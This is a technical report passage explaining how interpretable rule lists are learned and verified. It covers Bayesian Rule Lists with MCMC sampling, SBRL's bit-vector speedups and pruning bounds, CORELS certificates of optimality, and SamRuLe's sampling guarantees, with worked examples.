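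Lowering λ thus does little to shorten a list learned from a large dataset. Halving it makes each rule only half as plausible, a change of 0.7 on the log scale. A firm limit on the number of rules works better. The forerunner suggests imposing one by giving zero prior probability to any list the user considers unreadable.

### Choosing one list to print

The posterior is a distribution over lists, but a doctor or judge needs a single list. Letham and colleagues advise against choosing the most probable one, the *maximum a posteriori* list, because it tends to be too short.

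The most probable single list may be a short one because there are many more long lists than short ones. With λ = 3, the prior gives two-rule lists and three-rule lists the same total probability. But 300 single-condition candidates allow 89,700 ordered lists of two rules and 26.7 million of three, so each three-rule list gets only 1/298 of the prior probability of each two-rule list. Several three-rule lists may also fit the data about equally well and split the posterior probability, leaving a two-rule list as the most probable single one.

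The Titanic table shows this on a small scale. There are 25 possible rules to add to the end of the two-rule list, counting single conditions and the pairs that apply to at least one person. None of the resulting lists is more probable than the two-rule list, but together they are about 1.3 times as probable. Among these 26 lists, the posterior probability of three rules is therefore higher than that of two, although the most probable list has two.

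A simulation for the 2013 forerunner used a true list of nine rules and a default. The most probable list was too short on small samples and matched the true list only with about 4,000 examples or more. That model had a different prior, so the figure doesn't apply exactly here.

To choose which list to print, Letham and colleagues first draw a large sample of lists from the posterior by *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), a random search that visits lists in proportion to their posterior probability. They calculate the sample's average number of rules per list and average number of conditions per rule. They round each average down and up to get a range, and keep only the lists that fall within both ranges. If the averages were 6.4 rules and 1.3 conditions, they would keep lists with six or seven rules and an average of one to two conditions per rule. They then print the most probable of the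 remaining lists. This list has a typical size, though some shorter list may be more probable.

### Averaging over many lists

A user who only wants predictions can average the predictions of all the lists, weighting each by its list's posterior probability, instead of choosing one list. For a woman in first class, the published Titanic list gives a 96.7% chance of survival, and the list without the first-class rule gives 92.8%. If those were the only two lists, their weights would be 36% and 64%, and the average would be 94.2%.

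Averaging over many rule lists usually predicts better than using a single list because it doesn't rely entirely on rules that the data only weakly support. Fragoso and Louzada (2015), in a review of the method, cite a 1994 result by Madigan and Raftery that averaging has a lower expected loss than using one model, when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. This result assumes that the models and their priors are right, but Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, also found better predictions on new data in their examples. On the stroke data, averaging raised the AUC of Letham and colleagues' method from 0.756 to 0.775. For male patients alone, their smallest group, it rose from 0.738 to 0.778.

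The averaged model is no longer transparent, since checking one prediction by hand would mean working through thousands of lists. Letham and colleagues suggest predicting with the average and showing the user a few probable lists as example explanations. But none of those lists produced the prediction on its own, and some may give a different one. Rudin's objection to explaining a black box with a second model would also apply. Anyone who needs a readable model has to accept the single list and its lower accuracy.

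### Recovering a known list

To check whether they could recover the right rules from the posterior, Letham and colleagues generated data from rule lists they had made up. Each dataset had 100 candidate rules, each of which applied to each example independently with probability one half. To build a list, they picked five candidates at random, put them in order and added a default rule. They drew the label probabilities from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so that most rules would be informative. They created 100 datasets at each of six sizes, from 100 to 5,000 examples.

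The distance between each sampled list and the true one was the smallest number of antecedents that had to be added, removed or replaced to turn one into the other. As the number of examples grew, this distance shrank and the posterior concentrated on the true list.

Small samples fall short in this set-up because the later rules capture few examples. The first rule captures about half the examples, the second captures half of what is left, and so on, so the fifth captures about one in 32. That is about three examples in a sample of 100, too few to tell the rule apart from the other candidates, but about 156 in a sample of 5,000.

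With real data, near-duplicate candidates may leave the posterior divided between near-identical lists even when the sample is large. The process that produced the data may also not resemble a rule list. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* searched for every rule list whose score, which combines errors with a penalty for size, came within 10% of a greedy decision tree's. It found none on three datasets, which covered bike rentals, customer churn and forest cover. The posterior compares rule lists only with one another, so it can concentrate on one list even when every list is a poor model. The user can detect this only by testing the list against other kinds of model on held-out data.

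## Searching for the best-scoring list at speed

The posterior gives every list a score, but there are too many lists to score them all. With 300 candidate rules, there are 2.3 trillion possible five-rule lists. Scoring those alone would take about ten years at 0.14 milliseconds per list, a speed that Yang and colleagues later reached on one dataset. Bayesian Rule Lists instead uses MCMC, which starts from one list and makes small random changes to it.

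### A random walk over lists

Letham and colleagues use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard form of MCMC. It works like this:

1. Draw a starting list at random from the prior.
2. Propose a change. The three kinds are moving a rule to another position, adding an unused candidate and removing a rule. The kind, the antecedent and its new position are all random, with equal probabilities.
3. Calculate an acceptance probability. With that probability, switch to the proposed list. Otherwise keep the current list and count it once more.
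4. Return to step 2, many thousands of times.

The sequence of lists that results is called a *chain*. For a current list *d* and a proposed list *d*\*, *Score-Based Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms* (2025) gives the usual acceptance probability, which in this notation is

min{1, [*p*(*d*\*) × *Q*(*d* | *d*\*)] / [*p*(*d*) × *Q*(*d*\* | *d*)]}

Here *p* is the posterior probability of a list, and *Q*(*d*\* | *d*) is the probability of proposing *d*\* from *d*. Only the ratio of the two posteriors matters, so the unknown constant in Bayes' rule cancels, as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) points out. For a list of *m* rules drawn from *M* candidates, *Q* is 1/(*m*(*m* − 1)) for a particular move, 1/((*M* − *m*)(*m* + 1)) for a particular addition and 1/*m* for a particular removal. The 1/3 probability of choosing each kind of change also cancels.

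The Titanic table has 27 candidate rules if rules can have up to two conditions. Suppose the current list has two rules ("male and adult", then "third class") and the search proposes adding "first class" at the end. The longer list is 1.8 times less probable, so the ratio of the posteriors is 0.56. There are 25 unused rules × 3 positions = 75 possible additions, but only three possible removals from the longer list, so the correction is 75/3 = 25. Multiplying the posterior ratio by this correction gives about 14, so the search always accepts the addition. It accepts the reverse step with probability 1.8/25, or about 7%. Without the *Q* terms, the code would accept this removal every time, and the time spent on the longer list relative to the shorter one would be 25 times too small.

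Unlike greedy learners, which never undo a choice, this search accepts some changes that make the list worse. A chain can therefore drop a poor first rule if the intermediate lists aren't too improbable.

### Several chains, and when to stop

A chain visits lists in the right proportions only in the long run, and nobody knows in advance how long that is. Letham and colleagues ran three chains from independent starting lists, discarded the first half of each, and compared the remaining halves using R̂, the standard deviation of the log posterior over all the chains pooled, divided by its typical standard deviation within a chain. For two chains whose log posteriors averaged −105 and −115, each with a standard deviation of 2, the pooled standard deviation would be about 5.4 and R̂ about 2.7. Letham and colleagues accepted a run when R̂ was below 1.05.

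On the simulated data, 20,000 steps were enough. The stroke data needed 50,000 steps in four of the five folds and 100,000 in the fifth. All three chains together took about 21 minutes per fold on one processor core. A support vector machine, which is a black-box classifier, took about five hours, and a random forest, which averages many trees, took nearly 12.

Standards have since become stricter. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) found that R̂ can dip below 1.1 well before the chains converge, and that the older version doesn't detect a problem when chains have the same average but different spreads. They recommend a new rank-based version, at least four chains, a threshold of 1.01, and a sample worth at least 400 independent draws.

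More data can make convergence harder. None of the three changes replaces one rule with another in a single step, so a chain must pass through an intermediate list. If every count in the Titanic table were ten times larger, the chain would accept the removal of the first-class rule less than once in 10¹⁷ attempts, so in practice it could not reach a better list by removing that rule first.

Samplers for decision trees can be very slow to converge. *A Mixing Time Lower Bound for a Simplified Version of BART* (2022) proves that for one simplified tree sampler, the time to converge grows at least exponentially with the number of examples. In simulations for *On Mixing Rates for Bayesian CART* (2023), the time to find the right splits grew exponentially with their depth in the tree. *On the Computational Efficiency of Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (2024) gives a milder lower bound for sums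 of trees, which grows with the square root of the number of examples in some settings.

These theorems don't cover rule lists. Letham and colleagues argue that lists are easier to search than trees because there are far fewer lists of pre-mined rules. Their tic-tac-toe test fits that view, since the list sampler reached perfect accuracy while a Bayesian tree sampler reached only 71%, well below the greedy trees. But the test is a single small problem without noise, and lists could be easier to search than trees and still be hard to search.

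### One bit per example

Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists (SBRL), the 2017 method of Yang and colleagues, keeps the same posterior and searches in a similar random way, by adding, removing and swapping rules, but each step takes much less computation. It looks only for the single most probable list and doesn't return a sample from the posterior, so a user who wants averaged predictions, or the list of typical length that Letham and colleagues recommend, still needs the original method.

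Most of the computing time goes into working out which rule captures which example. SBRL stores this information in *bit vectors*, rows of zeros and ones with one bit per training example. Before the search, the program computes a vector once for each candidate rule, marking the examples that satisfy its antecedent. Each rule in the current list has a second vector for the examples it captures. A processor can combine many bits in one instruction, and a vector for a million examples takes only 128 kilobytes, which fits in the processor's fast cache memory.

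In this example, the search proposes removing the diabetes rule. The bits represent the first six patients in the stroke table, from patient 1 on the left to patient 6 on the right.

| Rule | Satisfy the antecedent | Captured before | Captured after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Smoker | 001010 | 001010 | 001010 |
| 2. Diabetes | 110110 | 110100 | removed |
| 3. High blood pressure | 111011 | 000001 | 110001 |
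| Default | 111111 | 000000 | 000100 |

1. Diabetes captured 110100, so patients 1, 2 and 4 need a new rule.
2. Combine 110100 with the fixed vector for high blood pressure, 111011, using "and". The result is 110000, so patients 1 and 2 go to that rule. Combining this with its old captures, 000001, using "or" gives 110001.
3. Take 110000 away from 110100. That leaves 000100, so patient 4 falls through to the default.

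A change to rule 2 can't affect anything above it, so the program doesn't change the smoker rule and can reuse its likelihood. Patients 1, 5 and 6 had a new stroke, so the likelihood was 1/6 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/144 before the removal and is 1/6 × 1/12 × 1/2 = 1/144 after it. The diabetes rule didn't improve the likelihood, and the prior favours the shorter list.

Inserting a rule into the list affects only the rules from that position down, and swapping two rules affects only those two and the rules between them. Yang and colleagues report that reusing the computations for the unaffected rules cuts running time by about half.

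Yang and colleagues measured the total speedup by running four versions of the program on the Adult data, census records used to predict who earns over $50,000. The first was the original Python code, the second used bit operations in Python, the third added a faster arithmetic library, and the fourth was in C. The longer published account describes a test with ten folds and 20 chains of 5,000 steps, while the conference paper describes three folds and 20,000 steps, but both report that the C version was more than a hundred times faster than the original. The C version also introduced the reuse, so the test can't separate its effect from that of the change in language.

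To reduce the number of steps a chain needs, and not just the time each step takes, Yang and colleagues used two theorems that rule out parts of the search space.

### A limit on the length of the list

The first theorem is the length limit mentioned earlier. Any list longer than this limit must score worse than the empty list, which has only a default rule. Each added rule lowers the prior, because it is one choice among many, and no rule's likelihood term can exceed 1, so at some length even perfect predictions can't make up for the lower prior.

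Let *P* be the number of true-or-false features, and *N*₊ and *N*₋ the numbers of positive and negative examples, with *N* their total. If α = 1, the most probable list has at most *m* rules, where *m* is the largest whole number for which

λᵐ/*m*! ≥ [*N*₊! *N*₋! / (*N* + 1)!] × *b*₁ × *b*₂ × … × *b*ₘ

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood of the empty list. Each *b* is the number of unused antecedents available at a draw, and the proof uses the smallest values these could have, which come from using up the sizes with the fewest possible antecedents first. With five features, there is one antecedent with five conditions, five each with one and four, and ten each with two and three. The *b*'s are then 1, followed by the sequence 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 twice and the sequence 10, 9, …, 1 twice. There is also a trivial limit of 2ᴾ − 1, the number of possible antecedents.

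In the earlier example, with ten features, 100 examples of each label and λ = 3, the condition just holds at 36 rules, where the logarithm of the left side is −56.2 and that of the right side is −56.4. It fails at 37 rules, where the logarithms are −58.7 and −53.0. This limit keeps the search from considering very long lists, but 36 rules is still far more than a person would want to read, and the limit rises with the number of examples.

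### Ruling out a bad beginning

The second theorem gives an upper bound on the posterior of every list that starts with a given *prefix* (the first *p* rules of a list). If the bound is below the score of a list the search has already found, the most probable list can't start with that prefix.

The bound assumes that the rules still to come will classify every remaining example perfectly. Yang and colleagues justify this in two steps. First, they prove that splitting a mixed rule into two pure ones, each capturing examples of only one label, raises the likelihood. For example, a rule that captures three examples of each label scores 3! × 3!/7! = 1/140, while two pure rules that capture three examples each have a combined score of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Second, they prove that merging pure rules with the same label also raises the likelihood. One pure rule that captures six examples scores 1/7,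 compared with 1/16 for two that capture three each. The best conceivable ending for the list is therefore one rule that captures all the remaining positives and another that captures all the remaining negatives, whether or not such rules exist.

With α = 1 and a whole number for λ, the bound is the product of three parts:

- [λᵏ/*k*!] / Σⱼ(λʲ/*j*!), where *k* is the larger of *p* and λ and *j* runs from 0 to *M*. This is the highest prior probability that the length of such a list can have.
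- ∏ⱼ [*p*(*c*ⱼ)/*q*ⱼ × *s*ⱼ! *d*ⱼ!/(*s*ⱼ + *d*ⱼ + 1)!], where *j* runs from 1 to *p*. This is the prior and likelihood of the rules in the prefix. Rule *j* has *c*ⱼ conditions, *q*ⱼ is the number of unused candidates of that size, and the rule captures *s*ⱼ positive and *d*ⱼ negative examples.
- 1/(*S* + 1) × 1/(*D* + 1), where *S* and *D* are the numbers of positives and negatives that the prefix leaves over. This is the likelihood of the perfect ending.

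Both the conference paper and the longer version misprint the theorem, running the likelihood product from 0 to *m*, over the whole list. The proof in the longer version has 1 to *p*, which must be right, because the leftover examples already have their own factors in the third part. Implementing the misprinted range would add terms that make the bound too low, and the search could then discard the beginning of the best list.

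Among the six patients, the prefix "smoker" captures one with a stroke and one without, for a likelihood of 1/6, and leaves two of each. No list that starts with this prefix can have a likelihood above 1/6 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/54.

Yang and colleagues demonstrate the bound on tic-tac-toe. One prefix starts with "O in the bottom middle square" and continues with another rule about a single O, neither of which helps much in predicting who won. The theorem bounds the log posterior of every list with this prefix at −272.51. An earlier run had found a list that scored −105.012, made up of the eight ways for X to get three in a row. Every list with the prefix is therefore at least 10⁷² times less probable than the known one, so the search can discard the prefix.

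Another prefix consists of two rules that each describe three O's in a row. Both are excellent rules, since X can't have won on those boards. The prefix's bound is −35.90, which is above −105.012, so the search has to keep it. But there may be no list that scores −35.90, and the best list may start differently.

SBRL uses the bound only when the search restarts with a new random list. The program checks the list's first rule and draws another if the bound excludes it. Yang and colleagues report that this check alone made the search up to ten times faster in some cases. CORELS, the later method that can prove its list is the best, applies bounds throughout its search.

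### The 2017 experiments

Yang and colleagues tested SBRL on six public datasets with ten-fold cross-validation. Each run had 20 chains of 5,000 steps, one after another on a laptop, and each chain started from a list with one rule. These are the average times in seconds, next to the greedy tree learners CART and C4.5, random forests and an SVM:

| Dataset | SBRL | CART | C4.5 | Random forest | SVM |
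|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Nursery school applications | 3.8 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| Telecom customers | 5.2 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| Mushrooms | 9.2 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Adult | 18.0 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 23.5 | 238.5 |

On the Adult data, the random search took 14 of the 18 seconds, or 0.14 milliseconds per step. SBRL was slower than CART and C4.5 in every test, and took between 22 and 70 times as long as CART, although the paper's abstract says that it often runs faster than decision trees. Trying many settings for a tree would offset part of the tree's speed advantage. Still, 18 seconds is a short wait. RIPPER took about 1,000 seconds on the same data, which is odd for a method designed for speed and may reflect the particular implementation.

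SBRL did well on accuracy and size. On the Adult data, its AUC was only slightly below that of several black boxes and above that of the tree learners CART and C4.5. Even with its settings chosen on the test data, CART would at best have matched SBRL. On tic-tac-toe, Yang and colleagues tried many settings for the two tree learners, but none matched SBRL's combination of AUC and size. On the mushroom data, SBRL produced perfect models, as did CART and C4.5 after tuning, and all of these models had between 8 and 22 rules or leaves. The experiments included no neural networks, and Yang and colleagues say SBRL isn't meant to compete with them, so the results aren't evidence about the gaps that benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 measure.

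### Where the method reaches its limits

Two larger tests used US census data. With a million examples and about 1,000 candidates, SBRL took 2,700 seconds and CART took 2,000. With 50,000 examples and 50,000 candidates, SBRL took 9,000 seconds and CART took 84. SBRL had the higher AUC both times, 0.940 against 0.886 in the first test and 0.925 against 0.906 in the second.

The search therefore needs more computation as rows and candidates increase, although the two tests changed both at once and can't separate their effects. Each extra row lengthens every bit vector, and each extra candidate adds a vector to prepare and store and more possible changes to try. A list of ten rules has 3,190 possible additions with 300 candidates and about 550,000 with 50,000. A chain of 5,000 steps that proposes an addition a third of the time makes about 1,700 such proposals, which could cover half of the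 possible additions with 300 candidates but only 0.3% with 50,000. The number of steps therefore has to rise with the number of candidates, or the search will miss more of the good ones.

The running time of a greedy search over mined rules grows more predictably. *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists* (2019) describes Classy, a greedy search that repeatedly adds the rule with the largest gain per example captured. When the final list is short, its running time is roughly proportional to the number of rows times the number of candidate rules. But Classy cannot revise earlier rules, and the ability to do so was the reason for using a random search.

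SBRL also gives no proof that its list is the most probable. Yang and colleagues think it probably finds the best list, because CORELS can find and certify optimal lists for a similar problem. In *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling*, Pellegrina and Vandin (2024) speed up certified search by learning from a random sample. They are less confident in SBRL, which they class as a heuristic, and warn that its gap to the optimum may be substantial on hard problems.

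The tic-tac-toe lists support Pellegrina and Vandin. In the first fold, SBRL found the eight winning lines for X. In the second, it returned the eight winning lines for O and a default that predicts a win for X, which is wrong for draws because neither player has a line. Both lists have eight rules of three conditions, so they have the same prior probability, but the errors on draws give the second list a lower likelihood. Assuming X's lines were among the candidates in that fold too, the search failed to find a better list of the same length in 100,000 steps. In the third fold, it returned ten rules that mixed the two players' lines, with a default that was right on 96% of the test boards that reached it. All three lists are accurate, so a user who looked only at test accuracy might never notice when the search had missed a better list.

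### Signs of a failed run

The most direct way to test the search is to run it again on the same data with a different random seed. If the two runs return lists with different posterior scores, at least one run failed to find the best list. It's also a bad sign if only one chain out of twenty reaches the top score, or if that score is still rising near the end of the run. Longer chains or more chains may help. *A Mixing Time Lower Bound for a Simplified Version of BART* suggests raising the number of chains as the dataset grows, which seems sensible for lists too.

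Users of the R package *sbrl* have to do some of this themselves. Its manual, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, gives defaults of ten chains and 30,000 steps. The program returns only the best list it found, with no R̂ or score for each chain, but users can calculate a list's log posterior from the counts at each rule, as in the Titanic example.

Another check is to try every one-step change to the final list. With ten rules and 300 candidates, there are 3,190 additions, 10 removals and 45 swaps of two rules, which would take about half a second to test at the speed measured on the Adult data. If any of them raises the score, the search stopped too early. A rule that captures nobody is easy to spot, since removing it leaves the likelihood unchanged and nearly always raises the prior. Passing this check shows only that no one-step change helps. O's eight lines might well pass, because turning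 them into X's eight lines takes many changes, and the lists in between may score worse.

It therefore helps to score lists that the search didn't produce, such as one from a greedy learner or one that an expert wrote using the same candidates. If any of them scores higher than the search's result, the search has missed the best list, and the higher-scoring list is a good starting point for a new chain.

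A low R̂ calculated only from the log posterior can mislead, because chains stuck on quite different lists with similar scores will appear to have converged. This could easily happen on the mushroom data, where Yang and colleagues found that perfect lists of similar size had almost the same posterior. Comparing the chains' rules, and their predictions for the same cases, would reveal the difference.

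Different lists from different cross-validation folds are weaker evidence, because the training data differ too. On the telecom data, the lists varied between folds but tended to contain similar rules, such as one for new customers with fibre-optic internet. If repeated runs on the same data agree but the list predicts poorly on held-out cases, more steps are unlikely to help. The more likely causes are the candidates, the prior, or a pattern that a short rule list can't express.

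## Getting a guarantee on the learned list

A random search may return an excellent list, but the user can't tell whether a better one exists. If CORELS, the algorithm behind the three-rule arrest list, runs to the end, it returns the best list its candidate rules allow and a *certificate of optimality*, a proof that no list in the allowed class scores better on the training data. Angelino and colleagues wanted this proof because it settles whether an accurate rule list exists before anyone turns to a black box. If the list CORELS returns is poor, the candidate rules allow nothing better, whereas a poor list from a heuristic may be the fault of the search.

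### A fixed price per rule

CORELS predicts labels rather than probabilities. Each rule predicts the most common label among the training examples it captures, and a lower score is better:

score = share of training examples misclassified + *C* × number of rules

The penalty does not apply to the default rule. (Angelino and colleagues write the penalty as λ, but this report uses *C* because λ already stands for the expected length in the Bayesian prior.) With *C* = 0.01, an extra rule raises the score as much as misclassifying 1% of the data, so a list of three rules that gets 33% of the examples wrong scores 0.36.

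The CORELS penalty for each rule grows in proportion to the dataset, whereas the Bayesian prior's penalty is fixed and can always be outweighed by enough data. At *C* = 0.01, a rule in CORELS has to remove more than 70 errors on 7,000 examples, or more than 7,000 on 700,000. This keeps lists short however much data there is, but it also excludes any rule for a small group, even one that is always right. Because the two scores differ, a certificate from CORELS doesn't apply to the list with the highest posterior probability.

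### Discarding lists in bulk

CORELS uses *branch and bound*. Starting from the empty list, it builds prefixes by appending one unused candidate at a time. For each prefix, it calculates a lower bound, a score that no list starting with that prefix can improve on. If the bound is no better than the best score so far, CORELS discards the prefix and every list that starts with it. Once no prefixes remain, the best list found is optimal.

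Suppose a dataset has 7,000 people, *C* is 0.01, and the best list so far has three rules and 2,310 errors, for a score of 0.36. The search then reaches a two-rule prefix that captures 3,000 people and gets 980 of them wrong.

Rules added at the end can capture only people whom the earlier rules did not, so the prefix's errors are permanent, as is its penalty. If every remaining prediction is right, the errors contribute 0.14 and the two rules 0.02, which gives a lower bound of 0.16. Any longer list has at least one more rule, which adds 0.01, so CORELS can raise the bound for extensions to 0.17. CORELS therefore keeps the prefix. Judging from this bound alone, a list with up to 19 more rules could still beat 0.36.

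Accounting for identical examples with different labels makes the bound much more realistic. If ten people satisfy the same antecedents and six of them were arrested again, any list makes the same prediction for all ten and gets at least four wrong. Suppose such groups account for 1,330 unavoidable errors among the 4,000 people the prefix does not classify. These errors add 0.19 to the bound, bringing it to 0.35, and the penalty for the next rule raises it to 0.36. CORELS then discards every extension of the prefix because none can beat the current list.

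The penalty also limits the length of an optimal list. The empty list gets at most half the examples wrong, so the best score is never above 0.5. A list with *m* rules scores at least *C* × *m* even if it makes no errors, so an optimal list can't have more than 1/(2*C*) rules, which is 50 here. The limit tightens as the search finds better lists, and with a current best score of 0.36 it is 36 rules.

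Another bound sets the minimum number of examples that each rule in an optimal list must classify correctly. Deleting a rule removes its penalty of *C* from the score. The examples it captured pass to later rules, which at worst misclassify all those it had right. If a rule had fewer than 70 of the 7,000 people right, deleting it would lower the score, so every rule in an optimal list must classify at least 70 people correctly.

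A candidate with support below *C* therefore can't appear in an optimal list, so the user can drop it while mining. The support limits described earlier rested on an assumption about what good rules look like, but a limit of *C* is provably safe for this score. A higher limit isn't guaranteed to be safe. Someone who mines at 10% support and then runs CORELS with *C* = 0.01 may, before the search begins, have discarded rules that belong in the best list.

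The last bound concerns the order of the rules. "Diabetes, then over 60" and "over 60, then diabetes" leave the same people uncaptured, so any ending works equally well after either. CORELS keeps only the order with the smaller bound. With 1,000 candidates and up to ten rules, this reduces the maximum number of prefixes from about 10³⁰ to 2.7 × 10²⁴, a factor of roughly 360,000. The same argument applies to prefixes with different antecedents that capture the same people, but Angelino and colleagues had no efficient way to use this.

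### How long the proof takes

Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on the Broward County arrests and on two sets of New York police stops, where the task is to predict whether officers will find a weapon. The arrest data have 6,907 people and about 122 candidates with up to two conditions. The smaller set of stops has 29,595 records and 46 single-condition candidates, and the larger has 325,800 records and at most 28 candidates.

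Officers found weapons in only about 5% of the smaller set and 3% of the larger, so the researchers resampled the training data to correct the imbalance. The resampled sets had 50,743 and 566,839 training examples. Without resampling, the empty list would have scored about 0.05 on the smaller set, so at *C* = 0.01 no optimal list could have had more than about five rules.

These are the average times for the smaller set of stops:

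| Penalty *C* | Rules in the best list | Longest prefix examined | Time to find the best list | Total time, including the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 6 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 11 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6–10 | 16–17 | 56 seconds | 27 minutes |

On the arrest data, with *C* = 0.005, CORELS found the best list in about a second and finished the proof in about a minute. Users can give CORELS a starting list from another method, but on data like these that would save little time, because nearly all of the run is spent on the proof.

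A search that is stopped early has often found an optimal list but not yet proved it optimal. The user still has a partial guarantee, because no unexamined list can score below the smallest lower bound among the remaining prefixes. If the best list found so far scores 0.36 and the smallest remaining bound is 0.34, that list's score is at most 0.02 above the optimum.

To find out which parts of the algorithm matter, Angelino and colleagues removed them one at a time. The figures show how many times longer the whole run took:

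| Part removed | Arrests | Police stops |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring prefixes with the lowest bound first | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Least data per rule | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Adding the next rule's penalty to the bound | 13 | 1.6 |
| Keeping only the best order | 8.4 | over 68 |
| Errors on identical examples | over 180 | 3.8 |

Two of the bounds are indispensable, each on a different dataset. Without the bound for identical examples, the arrest runs used about 250 gigabytes of memory and still didn't finish. The arrest data have only 13 basic conditions, so many people look identical but have different outcomes. No rule list can classify all of them correctly, but without this bound the search keeps extending lists as if the remaining rules could make no errors. On the police stops, the search examined prefixes of up to 11 rules. Eleven rules can be ordered in about 40 million ways, compared with 120 for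 the five-rule prefixes on the arrest data. That probably explains why removing the best-order bound hurt the search so much more on the police stops. The least-data bounds made little difference, partly because the mining step had already removed rare candidates.

With all its components enabled, CORELS examined 28 million prefixes on the arrest data in about 36 seconds on a laptop. Angelino and colleagues estimate that checking every prefix of up to ten rules would take 21 million years.

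Extra rows are less of a problem than extra candidates, because a row only lengthens the bit vectors, while a candidate multiplies the number of prefixes. Angelino and colleagues expect the most trouble from data with many relevant, highly correlated features, which make large regions of the search hard to rule out. A user whose run won't finish can raise *C*, mine fewer candidates or drop near-duplicates, but the certificate will then be for a narrower or different problem.

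### What the certificate leaves out

The proof covers only the training data. This mattered little in the arrest experiments, because average training accuracy was never more than about one percentage point above average test accuracy. But optimality gave the lists no clear advantage. Angelino and colleagues compared CORELS with eight other learners, including RIPPER, CART and Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists, and found no statistically significant differences in test accuracy. Results varied far more between folds than between algorithms.

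The proof also doesn't cover other thresholds. For most of their tests, Angelino and colleagues divided age into 18–20, 21–22, 23–25, 26–45 and over 45, so no list could use age to separate a 30-year-old from a 44-year-old. The example at the front of their paper has a band for ages 21–23 instead, and its second rule differs as a result. Each list can be optimal for its own bands. "Optimal" shouldn't be read too broadly, since on the page-layout data described earlier, a greedy tree with its own thresholds beat an optimal tree with fixed ones.

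The score also limits the guarantee because it weights all errors equally, so a missed weapon counts as much as a needless search. On the police data, the certificate also applies to the resampled training set, in which weapons are much more common than on the street.

A tree, a rule set or a neural network may also do better than the best list, but part of the calculation still applies to them. Any model that uses only the same true-or-false conditions must give the same prediction to people who match on all of them, so it will get some wrong when their outcomes differ. If these unavoidable errors come to 30% and the best list gets 33% wrong, no network trained on those conditions can reduce the training error by more than three percentage points.

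Anyone can calculate this floor in one pass over the data before fitting a model. But a network that receives exact ages can go below it, and a high floor may mean that the thresholds are too coarse. With many conditions, nearly every example is unique, and the floor drops too close to zero to be useful.

### A near-optimal list from a random sample

When a dataset has millions of rows, even a search that examines few prefixes can be slow. Pellegrina and Vandin developed SamRuLe, which draws a random sample of the rows and finds the optimal list for that sample with an exact algorithm such as CORELS. This list is guaranteed to be nearly optimal for the full dataset.

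The score is again the error rate plus a penalty per rule. Let *L*\* be the best possible score on the full dataset and *L* the full-dataset score of the list that SamRuLe returns. With probability at least 1 − δ,

*L* ≤ *L*\* + ε × max(*L*\*, θ)

The user chooses ε, θ and δ. With ε = θ = 0.1, if the best list scores 0.30, SamRuLe's list scores at most 0.33. If the best list scores 0.02, the limit is 0.03. The allowed margin is proportional to the best score when that score is above θ and fixed when it is below. A purely relative margin would require enormous samples when the best list is almost perfect.

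The guarantee also lets a user rule out an accurate short list without running an exact search on all the data. If SamRuLe's list scores 0.33 on the full dataset, then no list within the chosen size limits scores below 0.30, unless the guarantee fails, which happens with probability at most δ.

The sample has to be large enough that no list looks much better on it than on the full dataset. How large depends on how many different predictions the allowed lists can make. For lists with at most *k* rules, at most *z* conditions per rule and *d* true-or-false features, Pellegrina and Vandin measure this with

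ω = *kz* ln(2*ed*/*z*) + 2

where *e* is about 2.718. Writing *q* for ln(2/δ), the required sample size is the smallest *m* for which

√(3θ*q*/*m*) + √(2(θ + √(3θ*q*/*m*))(ω + *q*)/*m*) + 2(ω + *q*)/*m* ≤ εθ

The number of rows in the full dataset doesn't appear anywhere, so a billion rows need no larger a sample than a million. Solving the inequality with δ = 0.05, θ = 0.1 and at most two conditions per rule gives these sizes:

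| Features | Maximum rules | ε | Rows needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.1 | 236,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 304,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 399,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 13,400 |

Multiplying the number of features *d* by ten increases the required number of rows by only 29%, because *d* appears inside a logarithm. But tightening the precision ε from 0.5 to 0.1 requires about 18 times as many rows.

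On large datasets, Pellegrina and Vandin measured speed-ups of up to two orders of magnitude over exact methods. SamRuLe was at least as fast as recent heuristics and found better lists, with rules closer to those of the optimal list. It doesn't help on a dataset like the Broward arrests, which is smaller than most of the samples in the table. Sampling makes each prefix faster to evaluate but does little to reduce the number of prefixes, so it won't make a search with too many candidates feasible.

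If the training data are a random sample of the population, the same inequality indicates what theory alone can guarantee about new cases. With 7,000 training examples, 13 features, five rules of two conditions and θ = 0.35, the left side is about 0.10, so the list that is optimal on the training data could be up to ten percentage points worse in the population than the best list there. This is a worst-case figure, and the gap of about one point between training and test accuracy on the arrest data suggests that it is very pessimistic, so held-out data remain the better guide.

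### Counting the lists that are nearly as good

Many other lists may score almost as well as the optimal one. A user who has the Rashomon set, which contains every list within a chosen margin of the best score, can search it for a list with another advantage, such as avoiding a feature that is expensive to measure.

Branch and bound can enumerate the set of near-optimal lists with a looser cut-off. The search discards a prefix only if no list starting with it can score within the margin of the best, so it keeps some prefixes that can't beat the best score. Some of CORELS's shortcuts then stop working. The search can't keep only the best order of the same antecedents, because other orders may also be within the margin, and a rule that captures too little data for an optimal list may still appear in a near-optimal one.

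A large number of near-optimal lists is poor evidence that the data support many different explanations. Suppose the best list has three rules and scores 0.36, the margin is 10% and *C* = 0.01. Adding any three unused candidates just above the default rule raises the penalty by 0.03 and can't increase the number of errors, so the score stays below the cut-off of 0.396. With 300 candidates, this produces about 26 million near-optimal lists, many of which may predict exactly the same labels.

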